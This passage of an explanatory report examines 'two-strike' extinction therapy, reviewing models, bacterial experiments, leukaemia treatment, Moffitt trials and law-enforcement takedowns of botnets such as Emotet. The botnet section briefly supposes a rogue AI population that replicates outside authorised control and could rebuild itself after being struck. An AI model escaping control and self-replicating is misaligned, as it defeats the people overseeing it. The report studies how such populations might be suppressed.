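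Two drugs that each kill 45% of sensitive cells together kill about 70%, compared with 90% for a stronger single drug. Allowing for cell division and natural deaths, each cycle of the combination reduces the sensitive population to 48% of its previous size, while each cycle of the single drug reduces it to 16%. The combination kills more slowly but still works better, because a cell needs two mutations to escape it.

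The model's survival equation suggests why the combination needs drugs of about this strength. Cells that resist one drug decline in number only if the other drug kills more than 37.5% of them per cycle. They decline by 12% per cycle at a kill rate of 45%, but by only 4% at a kill rate of 40%, which gives them a long time to acquire a second mutation.

### Cells partly protected against both drugs

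Dabi and colleagues then let a tenth of all resistance mutations protect against both drugs, and varied the strength of that protection. At a strength of 0.5, a mutation cancels half of each drug's killing effect. The combination used two drugs together, each killing 40% of sensitive cells per cycle, and the sequence used one drug at a time, killing 80%. The researchers counted these as equal total doses.

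The sequence did better than the combination only when cross-resistance was above about 0.4. At 0.5, the sequence eliminated 63% of tumours, compared with 10% for the combination. As cross-resistance approached full strength, both schedules usually failed.

Dabi and colleagues attributed the sequence's advantage to the late part of the first strike. At a strength of 0.5, each cycle of the first drug reduces fully sensitive cells to 32% of their number and partly protected cells to 96%, while cells fully resistant to that drug increase to 160%. At first, the partly protected cells' share of the tumour grows because the sensitive cells die much faster. Once most of the sensitive cells are gone, the fully resistant cells outgrow the partly protected ones, whose share then falls by about 40% per cycle. The second drug kills the cells that have taken over. Under the combination, no other cell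 with a single mutation does better than a partly protected one, so the share of partly protected cells keeps rising.

Partly protected cells can persist even as their share falls, because cells in this model do not compete for space. They decline only if the drugs kill them faster than they divide. The next table applies the survival equation to their numbers.

| Strength of cross-resistance | Change per cycle with both drugs at 40% | Change per cycle with one drug at 80% |
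|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | −17% | −30% |
| 0.4 | −8% | −17% |
| 0.5 | +2% | −4% |
| 0.6 | +13% | +9% |
| 1.0 | +60% | +60% |

At a strength of 0.5, a small group of partly protected cells slowly grows under the combination and may regrow the tumour. Under the single drug, the group slowly shrinks and will eventually die out.

The difference arises partly from how the researchers divided the dose. At this strength, each drug in the combination kills 20% of the partly protected cells, so together they kill 36%, while the single drug kills 40%. If patients could take both drugs at 80%, the number of partly protected cells would fall by 42% per cycle, and the combination would probably do better again. In this model, cross-resistance makes the sequence better only if something also limits the total dose.

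Patil and colleagues wrote that two-strike therapy depends on drugs with low cross-resistance. This is compatible with the simulations, since the sequence that beat the combination still failed in more than a third of tumours. Choosing drugs with different targets helps but does not rule out cross-resistance. Dabi and colleagues noted that a cell can resist very different drugs by breaking down foreign chemicals faster or by producing more growth factor.

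### When patients cannot take two full doses

Side effects are the other main reason for giving drugs in sequence. Patil and colleagues considered a patient who can tolerate only a fixed total dose, which the doctor can divide between two drugs in any proportion. They assumed that both killing and side effects are proportional to the dose. In an equal mixture, a cell that resists one drug therefore faces the other at only half strength.

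Under some conditions, no mixture of two drugs can work. Suppose that resistant cells grow at 0.9 per day when no drug affects them, and that a full dose of either drug adds 1.2 per day to the death rate of the cells it can kill. Cells that resist only one drug then shrink at 0.3 per day under a full dose of the other. An equal mixture gives half a dose of each drug, so both types of resistant cell grow at 0.3 per day. An unequal mixture gives less than half a dose of one drug, so the cells that only that drug can kill grow even faster. Full doses given in turn can shrink each type while the drug that kills it is in use.

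This proves that the combination fails under those conditions, but not that the sequence is likely to succeed. Mixtures fail in this way when the growth rate of resistant cells is more than half the death rate that a full dose adds. In that case, unless resistance makes cells grow faster, the first drug clears sensitive cells more slowly than resistant ones regrow. With the rates above, the tumour in the worked example would never become small enough for two strikes to have much chance of eliminating it.

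In the worked example, half doses of both drugs are enough to reduce the number of cells that resist one of them. These cells would otherwise grow at 0.4 per day, but half a dose of the other drug adds 1.0 to their death rate, so their numbers fall at 0.6 per day. Giving both drugs at half strength leads to extinction about 99.9% of the time, compared with 99% for switching drugs at the nadir, and the doctor does not have to find the nadir. For a tumour of 100 million cells, the combination has about a 93% chance of causing extinction, while the sequence has at most a 40% chance.

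Toxicity therefore favours a sequence only if the doses that a patient can take together are too weak to reduce the number of cells that resist one drug. Even then, doctors need not give the drugs one at a time. Dabi and colleagues pointed out that each strike could be a combination, with toxicity limiting how many drugs it includes.

### Antibiotics given together

In *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024) modelled whether splitting a dose between two antibiotics does more harm than good. In a simulated infection of ten billion bacteria, where each mutation protects against only one drug, half doses of two antibiotics were almost always better at preventing resistance than a full dose of one. They did not test giving the two drugs in sequence, so their results apply only to the effect of splitting a dose.

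The exceptions involved drugs with a steep dose–response curve, whose effect changes sharply with the dose. At low doses, halving the amount of such a drug may cut its effect to a quarter, whereas halving a drug with a shallow curve may reduce its effect by half or less. In some simulations with steep curves, one drug just above the dose that stops bacterial growth cleared an infection that two half doses did not. Before splitting a cancer drug's dose, a doctor would need to know how sharply its effect falls as the dose drops.

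Laboratory evidence also favours combinations. Jahn, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Compatibility of Evolutionary Responses to Constituent Antibiotics Drive Resistance Evolution*, grew the bacterium *E. coli* with 22 single antibiotics and 33 pairs. The pairs significantly limited new resistance overall, though some were much more likely than others to select for it.

The best proportions for a mixture are less certain. Dabi and colleagues found equal strengths best even when resistance to one drug arose much more often than resistance to the other, and Nyhoegen and colleagues considered an equal split a safe choice, though not always the best one. But Delaney, Letten and Engelstaedter (2025) found that the best ratio depended on the two mutation rates.

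Treating patients with several drugs at once has worked most clearly against tuberculosis and HIV. *Combination antimicrobial therapy to manage resistance* explains that combinations probably prevent resistance by leaving fewer organisms that can mutate and by making each organism need more mutations to survive. Doctors rarely combine drugs for this purpose in ordinary bacterial infections, because resistance seldom evolves during treatment and one drug usually works.

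Randomised trials of antibiotics have not settled the question. *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance* pooled 29 trials with 5,054 patients and found that the odds of acquiring resistance were 1.23 times as high with more antibiotics as with fewer (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.25). That range includes both a substantial benefit and substantial harm. Most of the trials did not have resistance as their main outcome. They also covered different infections and drugs, so we can infer little from the average about tuberculosis, let alone cancer.

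### When each schedule wins

Giving both drugs at once is better if the patient can tolerate enough of each to shrink the cells that resist the other, and if mutations that protect against both are rare or weak. The advantage is greater for larger tumours.

Giving the drugs in sequence is better if full doses given one after another can do this, but side effects or interference between the drugs make the doses in a combination too weak. Partial cross-resistance can add to the sequence's advantage when the total dose is limited. The first drug must also shrink the tumour far enough, and the doctor must switch drugs when the tumour is near its smallest size.

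Neither schedule is likely to work if many cells have a mutation that fully protects them against both drugs.

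## Has it worked in laboratory cultures or in patients?

Researchers have tested sequences of treatments most directly in bacteria, which multiply so fast that a population can collapse, recover or die out within days. Some sequences wiped out populations that a single drug at the same strength rarely eliminated. In patients, the best precedent is childhood leukaemia, which doctors usually cure with a long series of drug combinations. Three small trials explicitly use extinction therapy, but none randomly assigns patients to switch treatments early or late.

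### A virus followed by an antibiotic

In *A Window of Opportunity to Control the Bacterial Pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2014), Torres-Barceló, Arias-Sánchez and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the two-strike plan. They grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium especially dangerous to people with cystic fibrosis, and treated it with a phage, a virus that kills bacteria. Some cultures also received the antibiotic streptomycin, either at the same time or 12 or 24 hours later.

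The phage reduced the density of bacteria about a millionfold without eliminating them. After 70 hours, every culture that had received only the phage or only the antibiotic had regrown almost to the level of the untreated ones. Of the 54 cultures that received both, 30 still had fewer than 100,000 bacteria per millilitre, while an untreated culture could have more than a billion.

The antibiotic, streptomycin, worked best if added after 12 hours, when the phage had reduced the bacteria most. Cultures on this schedule ended with the fewest bacteria, and the survivors were the least resistant to either the phage or the antibiotic. More than doubling the dose of streptomycin made no significant difference.

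Torres-Barceló and colleagues suggested different reasons why the other two schedules did worse. Phages reproduce inside bacteria and rely on them to make proteins. Streptomycin stops bacteria from making proteins, so giving both at once probably produced fewer phages. By 24 hours, the bacteria had probably begun to recover. We can infer little from the interference between phages and streptomycin about giving two cancer drugs together, but the weaker result at 24 hours fits the case for striking before a population regrows.

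The bacteria's low numbers seem to have mattered more than any trade-off between resistance to the phage and resistance to streptomycin. Cultures that became more resistant to the phage also tended to become more resistant to streptomycin.

The researchers left the phage in the culture when they added the antibiotic, so the second strike supplemented the first rather than replacing it. They measured suppression, not extinction. A 1.5-millilitre culture just under their limit could still contain about 150,000 bacteria, and they stopped the experiment 58 hours after the best-timed strike. Some cultures may have died out, because samples from about 20 of the 54 apparently failed to grow even in plain medium.

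### Switching antibiotics every twelve hours

In *High potency of sequential therapy with only β-lactam antibiotics*, Batra, Roemhild and colleagues (2021) followed 756 populations of the same species for 48 days and counted how many went extinct. They tested three sets of three antibiotics. Some populations received one drug throughout. For others, the drug changed every 12 hours, every 48 hours or in an irregular order.

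The doses reduced growth by about 75% but were low enough for the bacteria to survive and adapt. Every 12 hours, the researchers moved 2% of each culture to fresh medium and discarded the rest. A population therefore had to multiply fiftyfold between transfers to maintain its size, and one that grew too slowly dwindled away.

The table includes an earlier experiment by the same research group.

| Antibiotics | Number of drug classes | Populations that died out |
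|---|---:|---:|
| Carbenicillin, cefsulodin, doripenem | 1 | 27.2% |
| Carbenicillin, ciprofloxacin, gentamicin (earlier experiment) | 3 | 15% |
| Ticarcillin, azlocillin, ceftazidime | 1 | 13.3% |
| Ciprofloxacin, streptomycin, doripenem | 3 | 0% |

The two single-class sets did about as well as the earlier mixed set and far better than the new one. Batra and colleagues had expected them to do badly because all their drugs are β-lactams, the family that includes penicillin. These drugs attack bacteria in the same way, so one mutation might protect against all three drugs in a set.

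Within the β-lactam sets, switching every 12 hours caused many more extinctions than switching every 48 hours or not at all. In the most successful set, most extinctions happened in the first six days, before the bacteria had adapted.

Doripenem seems to explain much of that set's success. Bacteria became resistant to it less often than to the other two, and resistance to those drugs often did not protect against it. The researchers collected 60 resistant mutants for each drug and tested them against the other two drugs. Of the mutants resistant to cefsulodin, 93% also resisted carbenicillin, but only 50% resisted doripenem. Of those resistant to carbenicillin, 36% resisted doripenem.

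Extinction was more common on schedules where resistance to one drug was less likely to protect against the next. This agrees with the two-strike models, in which the second drug fails if some cells already resist it. It also suggests doctors should measure cross-resistance directly, because a drug's class can be a poor guide. But the analysis compared only 16 schedules in one strain of bacteria, and the schedules differed in other ways, such as how regularly the drugs alternated. Irregular orders also caused more extinctions.

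These experiments did not test a switch at the nadir. The fast schedules changed drugs at fixed times and kept returning to earlier drugs, so they were closer to Goldie and Coldman's alternating chemotherapy than to a single well-timed second strike.

### When it pays to wait for resistance

A different approach deliberately lets resistance to one drug spread before switching to a second, to exploit collateral sensitivity, in which resistance to the first drug makes bacteria more sensitive to the second. In the model in *Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria*, very fast switching almost never eliminated the population, because resistant bacteria had no time to take over.

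This happens because the doses are low. The simulated environment can support 100 bacteria without drugs. Either antibiotic halves the growth of sensitive bacteria, which leaves a stable population of about 50 that neither drug can eliminate. Bacteria that resist the first drug grow at full speed under it but at only 2.5% of that speed under the second. At that rate the environment can support only two or three of them, and the researchers counted any population below five as extinct.

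The second drug therefore works only if bacteria resistant to the first have replaced almost all the others. When the population had 95 of these resistant bacteria and two sensitive ones, the next switch had about a 55% chance of eliminating it. Adding one bacterium resistant to both drugs reduced the chance to about 26%.

The best time to switch drugs here is when the population is close to its largest, rather than near its smallest as in the two-strike cancer models. The cancer drugs in those models kill sensitive cells, so the doctor can switch without waiting for resistant cells to replace them. At high enough antibiotic doses, the bacteria died out no matter how often the researchers switched drugs.

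Each switch gives another chance of extinction. If the chance per switch is *p* and stays constant, the chance after *n* switches is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each switch has a 30% chance of success (*p* = 0.3), treatment succeeds 66% of the time with three switches and 83% with five. A longer treatment also gives double mutants more time to appear, which is why the surviving populations are more likely to resist both drugs. Waiting longer between switches raises *p* but allows fewer switches in the same time. For the values in this model, the best interval was about 42 times the average time a bacterium takes to divide at full speed.

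The strategy needs strong collateral sensitivity in both directions. Almost no populations died out when resistant bacteria could grow under the other drug at more than about 30% of the rate of sensitive bacteria. The model also uses a population of about 100 and a mutation rate of one in a thousand, so its timings do not carry over to a tumour.

Laboratory results show that a late switch can sometimes work. In *Sequential antibiotic exposure restores antibiotic susceptibility* (2025), researchers made 16 populations of *E. coli* evolve resistance to each of several pairs of drugs in turn. With gentamicin and piperacillin, in either order, half the populations died out and half survived, which would be a poor result for a patient who had another treatment option.

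The right moment to switch drugs can also change as resistance develops. In *Dynamic collateral sensitivity profiles highlight opportunities and challenges for optimizing antibiotic treatments* (2025), researchers exposed 20 populations of another bacterium, *Enterococcus faecalis*, to rising doses of ceftriaxone for 14 days. Each day they tested a sample against doxycycline. How well doxycycline worked depended on the day of the switch, so a single test of collateral sensitivity could mislead a doctor about when to switch.

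### Sensitivity that lasts for minutes

A first antibiotic can also make bacteria more vulnerable to a second without any mutation. In *Robust antibiotic sensitization of pathogenic Pseudomonas aeruginosa via negative hysteresis*, Buchholz, Upterworth and colleagues (2026) found that brief treatment with a β-lactam made *Pseudomonas* absorb more gentamicin afterwards. At a high dose, one minute of treatment was enough. The effect began to fade after about 45 minutes without the drug and had almost disappeared after 80.

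The order mattered, because giving gentamicin first tended to protect bacteria against β-lactams. The effect appeared in many strains, including resistant ones, but only in growing bacteria. In this case, the best time for a second strike depends on how long the cells remain stressed and has little to do with population size.

This kind of sensitivity was linked to extinction in the group's earlier experiment with three classes of drug, but Batra and colleagues found no such link among the β-lactams.

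Some evidence from patients suggests that giving antibiotics in sequence can help. Roemhild and Schulenburg (2019), in *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*, described a largely forgotten study in *The Lancet* in which sequential treatment increased eradication of *Pseudomonas* in people with cystic fibrosis. The study was small, so it provides only weak support. They also cited clinical trials in which rapid sequences of drugs worked against *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium.

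### Childhood leukaemia

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, makes up about a quarter of childhood cancers. Chen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, presented the treatment for this disease as an extinction therapy that doctors had developed without calling it that.

Treatment begins with induction, four to six weeks of combination drug therapy that produces a complete remission in 95% of patients. The combination often includes doxorubicin, which damages cells directly, and vincristine, which disrupts cell division. Without waiting for a relapse, doctors spend the next several months on consolidation, using drugs that work in other ways, such as cyclophosphamide, methotrexate and etoposide. They then give lower doses for two or three years as maintenance, sometimes using vincristine again.

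In studies at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, the share of children who had a long-term remission or cure rose from less than 10% of those treated between 1962 and 1966 to more than 90% of those treated between 2000 and 2017.

Chen and colleagues credited new drugs and combinations as well as frequent switching. These causes are hard to separate because each phase may use several drugs at once. As the previous section showed, a combination can prevent resistance even without a later switch. More treatment in total could also have cured more children, whatever the order of the drugs.

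Outcomes improved decade by decade from the 1960s. Chen and colleagues reported that doctors have typically rotated several combinations within the early phases, changing them every few weeks or months, since the 1990s. Part of the improvement therefore came before this practice was typical, though the simpler sequences used earlier may have contributed to it.

Doctors also arrived at the regimen by trial and error, as *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* acknowledges. They did not calculate when each child's leukaemia would reach its nadir, or choose drugs to push it below a minimum viable population, so the cures cannot confirm the models' timing rules. Maintenance fits the models particularly poorly, because two or three years of low-dose treatment gives cells a long time to adapt.

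Treatment of childhood leukaemia shows that doctors can treat successfully after the visible cancer has gone, and that many children can complete years of sequential treatment. To measure the effect of switching early, researchers would need to compare these children with others who received the same drugs but switched only at relapse, and it would be indefensible to withhold effective treatment until then.

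### Drug treatment after surgery

Many patients with breast cancer receive drugs after surgery even though scans show no remaining tumour. This treatment, called adjuvant therapy, resembles extinction therapy because it targets a small, hidden population of cancer cells. According to Artzy-Randrup and colleagues, researchers find stray cancer cells in the blood or bone marrow of up to 40% of patients whose breast cancer appears confined to one place.

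They cited a trial in more than 500 women at high risk of relapse whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Six four-week cycles of a four-drug combination raised three-year survival from 69% to 84%. Modern drugs almost completely prevent metastases from small tumours that have not reached the lymph nodes and carry large amounts of HER2, a protein that drives growth, but they reduce the risk only moderately in more advanced cancers.

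Surgery removes cells by location, whether or not they resist drugs, so the remaining cells should be no more resistant than before. After a first drug, by contrast, most of the surviving cells may be resistant to it. The success of adjuvant therapy therefore supports treating cancer while it is small, but provides little evidence about whether a second drug can eliminate the cells that survive a first.

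The failures point to a problem that the two-strike models leave out, which is that some cancer cells stop dividing and can remain dormant for years before growing again. Many chemotherapy drugs act mainly on dividing cells, so a short second strike might miss the dormant ones however well the doctor timed it. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues noted that bone marrow transplants allowed doctors to give far higher doses of these drugs, but did not produce cures.

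Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have tried drugs aimed at dormant cells. Penn Medicine's *Pioneering strategy may keep breast cancer from coming back* describes experiments in which two drugs already approved for other conditions cleared residual tumour cells in mice, which then survived longer without relapse. Each drug targets something dormant cells rely on. One targets autophagy, in which a cell recycles its own parts, and the other targets mTOR, a protein that helps to control growth.

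The team then tested the bone marrow of breast cancer survivors who had finished treatment within the past five years and had clear scans. Those with dormant tumour cells could join the CLEVER trial, which randomly assigned them to one of the drugs or both. Treatment cleared the cells in most patients within 6 to 12 months. After a median of 42 months, the cancer had returned in only two patients, according to Penn Almanac's version of the article.

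This resembles a second strike, and the bone marrow test can show whether hidden cells remain, which extinction therapy usually has no way to check. But patients received the drugs some time after their earlier treatment had ended, not at a calculated nadir. All the groups received active treatment, so the low number of recurrences cannot show how many the drugs prevented.

### The rhabdomyosarcoma trial

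Moffitt Cancer Center sponsors all three trials named for the idea. The table uses May 2026 registry records for the first two, *Evolutionary Therapy for Rhabdomyosarcoma* and *First Strike, Second Strike Therapies for High Risk Metastatic Castration Sensitive Prostate*. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* described the breast trial as still enrolling in September 2026.

| Cancer | Patients | Main outcome | Recruitment | Main data due |
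|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Rhabdomyosarcoma | 12 | Three-year event-free survival | Closed | July 2026 |
| Prostate | 32 | Three-year survival | Closed | July 2027 |
| Breast | 15 planned | Share of patients completing the sequence | Open | April 2027 |

Rhabdomyosarcoma is a soft-tissue cancer that mainly affects children. The trial is for patients whose cancer has spread and contains a particular fused gene. Only 6% of these patients survive for three years without an event such as a relapse, according to the National Cancer Institute's entry for the trial, *Evolutionary Inspired Therapy for the Treatment of Fusion Positive Newly Diagnosed, Metastatic Rhabdomyosarcoma*. The researchers hope to raise this to 35%.

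The trial has four treatment arms:

- In the first-strike arm, patients take vinorelbine, dactinomycin and cyclophosphamide for 43 weeks.
- In the second-strike arm, they start with vincristine, dactinomycin and cyclophosphamide. Once scans show a complete response, they have two more three-week cycles and then switch to vinorelbine and low-intensity cyclophosphamide tablets for 24 months. Patients without a complete response switch after week 42 if the cancer has not grown.
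- In the adaptive arm, doctors pause treatment when the tumour shrinks and resume it when the tumour returns to its original size.
- In the conventional arm, patients receive one of several standard chemotherapy regimens.

Only the second-strike arm closely follows the extinction plan, but its two strikes are fairly similar. Both include cyclophosphamide, and vincristine and vinorelbine are related drugs that disrupt cell division in similar ways. A cell resistant to the first strike might therefore also resist the second. Waiting two cycles after a complete response may help if the tumour is still shrinking, but doctors cannot tell from a clear scan whether it is.

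Patients and their doctors choose the treatment arm, according to Moffitt Cancer Center's *Evolutionary Inspired Therapy for Newly Diagnosed, Metastatic, Fusion Positive Rhabdomyosarcoma*. One aim is to learn what families prefer when no option is good. But letting patients choose makes the arms hard to compare, because sicker patients might choose differently from healthier ones.

Twelve patients is also very few for four arms. Suppose three chose the second-strike arm. If the treatment raised three-year event-free survival from 6% to 35%, there would still be a 27% chance that none of the three reached three years without an event. If it had no effect, there would be a 17% chance that at least one did.

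An unusually good result for the whole group would be more informative. If the true rate of reaching three years without an event were 6%, four or more of the 12 patients would do so in fewer than 1 in 200 such trials. Such a result would suggest that something had improved, but could not show whether the cause was the schedule, better general care or a healthier group of patients.

### The prostate trial

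The prostate trial comes closest to the worked example in the 2019 proposal. It enrolled men with high-risk cancer that had spread but still responded to hormone treatment. Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues described the schedule in 2024 in *A phase IIa study of sequential ("first strike, second strike") therapies*.

For the first strike, patients receive androgen deprivation therapy by injection, together with either abiraterone or a drug that stops male hormones from acting on the cancer (apalutamide or enzalutamide). The first strike ends at the start of week 13 if PSA has fallen by more than 90%. Otherwise it ends after 18 weeks, whatever the PSA level is by then. Within three weeks of the first strike ending, patients begin four cycles of docetaxel while continuing the injections.

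Men who then have a PSA below 0.1 nanograms per millilitre and a clear prostate biopsy continue only the injections. The others have two more cycles of docetaxel and six doses of tislelizumab, which helps the immune system attack cancer.

In the 2019 plan, abiraterone instead followed the initial hormone treatment as a separate strike. Giving the two hormone treatments together should make the first strike stronger, and docetaxel then attacks the cancer in a different way.

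The switching rule is practical, but it does not locate the nadir, so some patients may switch while their PSA is still falling and others after resistant cells have begun to multiply. A 90% fall is also modest compared with those in the models. If PSA tracked the number of cells exactly, a cancer of a hundred billion cells would shrink to ten billion, which is still more than a thousand times the size that Patil and colleagues found two strikes could reliably clear. Many patients may have a much larger fall, but the rule does not require one.

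By early 2024, Zhang and colleagues had enrolled 20 of a planned 31 patients, and the trial had passed an interim check for futility. This means the results were not poor enough to stop the trial, but it does not show that the treatment works. In December 2025, FDAAA TrialsTracker's page for the trial, *NCT05189457*, showed no results and gave a July 2028 deadline for reporting them.

Survival matters to patients, but it doesn't directly test for extinction, because the men continue hormone injections after the second strike and the injections could suppress any remaining cancer. To find out whether the strikes had eradicated the cancer, doctors would have to stop all treatment and see whether it returned.

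The trial has no comparison group, so the researchers will have to judge survival against results from other patients. If 24 of the 32 men (75%) were alive after three years, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%, because of chance alone. The result also wouldn't show whether the same drugs would have worked as well if the men had taken them together.

### The breast trial

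The breast trial uses the longest sequence of the three. It is for women with metastatic cancer that grows in response to hormones and does not have high levels of HER2. MedPath's *A Pilot Study of Sequential ("First Strike, Second Strike") Therapies* lists four strikes:

1. Cyclophosphamide and docetaxel, with GM-CSF, a protein that stimulates white blood cells.
2. Sacituzumab govitecan or trastuzumab deruxtecan, which are antibodies that carry a cell-killing drug to the tumour.
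3. Capecitabine, another chemotherapy drug.
4. Fulvestrant, which blocks the effect of oestrogen, with ribociclib or abemaciclib, which block two proteins that cells use to divide.

This order is more varied than the one in the rhabdomyosarcoma trial, though three of the four strikes use some form of chemotherapy. The cancer may also already be resistant to the last strike, because all the women have had hormone treatment and some may have had a drug of the same type as ribociclib or abemaciclib. The published entry gives the order of the drugs but no rule for when to switch.

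The researchers mainly want to know whether women can complete the whole sequence within 18 months. Secondary outcomes include safety and whether scans show any remaining disease. According to Moffitt Cancer Center's *A Pilot Study of Sequential ("First Strike, Second Strike") Therapies*, the team will also look for biomarkers that predict a response and use the results to refine a mathematical model.

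A trial of 15 patients can reveal a serious practical problem. If most of them drop out because of side effects, the sequence will need to change before a larger trial. If 12 of the 15 finish, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Even a few complete remissions would be hard to interpret, because the women receive several effective drugs and scans cannot detect small remnants of cancer.

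*Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, whose authors include Gatenby and other Moffitt researchers, described breast-specific clinical evidence for extinction therapy as "currently absent". It also mentioned a multi-institution trial in metastatic Ewing sarcoma, a bone and soft-tissue cancer, and a study of sequential treatment intended to cure HER2-positive breast cancer.

### Larger trials of an early switch

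Two larger breast cancer trials, PADA-1 and SERENA-6, tested part of the idea by changing treatment before scans showed the cancer growing. Doctors monitored tumour DNA in the blood for mutations in ESR1, the oestrogen receptor gene. These mutations can make some hormone treatments less effective. When one appeared, doctors randomly assigned patients to switch drugs or continue as before.

Switching early delayed progression in both trials. In SERENA-6, patients who switched to the drug camizestrant had a 29.7% chance of being alive without progression after 24 months, compared with 5.4% for those who did not. About 70% of the patients who switched had progressed or died by then, so the figures show that switching delayed treatment failure rather than preventing it. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* overstated the result by presenting it as a "first strike–second strike"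 approach that prevented treatment failure.

These trials provide stronger evidence on timing than the three named for extinction therapy, but they tested a later switch. Doctors waited to change drugs until resistant cells had released enough DNA to detect, whereas extinction therapy calls for a new drug while those cells are still very few.

The comparison is also biased in favour of switching early. For patients who continued their original treatment, the measured period ended when that treatment failed, so any benefit from their next drug was not counted. For patients who switched early, the period included the benefit of two drugs. Overall survival would be a fairer measure, because it would include the benefit of later treatment in both groups.

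## What happens when criminal computer networks are hit in successive waves?

Police and technology companies have struck several criminal computer networks more than once, and most of the networks came back. These cases are the closest recorded parallel to repeated strikes on a population of unwanted software. Many of the targets are botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. A botnet grows by infecting more machines, and a takedown can shrink it within days, so its size can follow the same U-shaped curve as a tumour's.

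Botnets also have human operators, who can rebuild them after a strike. A rogue AI population, meaning copies of an AI system that run and replicate outside anyone's authorised control, differs mainly in that it might rebuild itself.

| Target | Did the later strike differ in kind? | Was the target still depleted? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS-for-hire sites, 2022–23 | No | No | Every site seized in the second wave returned |
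| Emotet, 2021 | Yes | Yes | It disappeared for months, then returned |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Mostly no | Yes | It lost most of its known servers but survived |
| StealC, 2026 | Partly | Unclear | Too early to tell |

### Two waves against DDoS-for-hire sites

The best measurements are of booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription costs as little as a few dollars a month. Booters are competing services rather than a single botnet, but several independent groups count the attacks.

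In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) reports that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one booter quickly reopened at a new web address.

A larger campaign began four years later, on 14 December 2022. The FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, and police arrested seven people. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the campaign's effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*, working partly with the police forces involved. Twenty-three of the services never returned. The other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

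The number of attacks also fell, by 20–40% overall in Vu and colleagues' summary, though estimates of the drop differed depending on who counted the attacks.

| Who counted | Attacks per week before the first wave | Attacks per week afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decoy machines run by Cambridge researchers | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| A second network of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| The network company NETSCOUT (attacks of the type most linked to booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
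| The booters themselves | 55 million | 45 million |

The effect lasted about six weeks at most. The seizures may explain only part of the fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four counts had shown a significant drop the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites an earlier study of spam botnets, in which most takedowns also had little effect after six weeks.

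The second wave came on 5 May 2023, about three months after attacks had rebounded. Police seized 11 booters, and all of them returned. None of the four counts showed a significant change.

Nine of the 11 booters had already come back from the December seizures, and all nine returned again. If their operators had been as likely to quit as the original group, the chance of this would have been about one in 350. Vu and colleagues suggested that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. The first wave would then have left a group that was harder to discourage, much as a drug leaves resistant cells. Cancer models predict roughly this result when a doctor repeats the first drug after a relapse. Practice probably helped the operators too, because they got their replacement sites running faster the second time.

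But the second wave was also much smaller than the first, so it might have failed even with perfect timing. Two large booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves.

While the market was depleted, the campaign also targeted customers looking for a replacement. Britain's National Crime Agency had set up fake booters in advance. People who registered were warned that DDoS attacks are illegal, and officers visited a few of those people in person. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded within about a week of the peak on 30 December. Attack numbers still recovered by February. This second strike was well timed but weak, and it was aimed mainly at British users of a worldwide market.

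### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware aimed at bank accounts. Its operators later used it to break into computers and sell access to other criminals, who stole data or installed ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers and redirected infected computers to machines run by the police, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

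The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected with Emotet between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. Police replaced Emotet on the servers with a file of their own, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but left in place any other malware Emotet had installed.

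A second blow followed on 25 April, when the police software uninstalled Emotet from the infected computers, removing them from the network. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office led this step, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The operators had already lost control of the computers in the January strike, so the timing was close to what advocates of extinction therapy recommend.

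The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes the uninstall as effectively wiping out the botnet. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports some leftover emails in the weeks after the January takedown, then no new Emotet activity until 15 November, less than seven months after the uninstall.

The new network's operators installed Emotet on machines that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled, as ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* explains. In earlier years Emotet had installed TrickBot. The operators restocked the network much as people restocked some of the cleared Galápagos islands with goats; it did not grow back from a few infected computers that the police had missed.

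*Emotet Redux* (2022), by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of a large internet carrier, reports about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries between November 2021 and early March 2022. The number grew little until mid-January, although the servers had been running since November. The revived network was probably much smaller than the old one, in which police counted 1.6 million infected computers. The two totals are not directly comparable, because police counted from inside the network over nine and a half months, while the carrier watched internet traffic for less than four.

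Emotet also went quiet in July 2022 and resumed in early November, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*. Operators sometimes stop for their own reasons, so a takedown may not fully explain the lull that follows it.

### TrickBot

Criminals used the TrickBot network to spread ransomware. In autumn 2020, a Pentagon hacking division and a coalition led by Microsoft both tried to disable it before the US election, as CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* (2020) reports.

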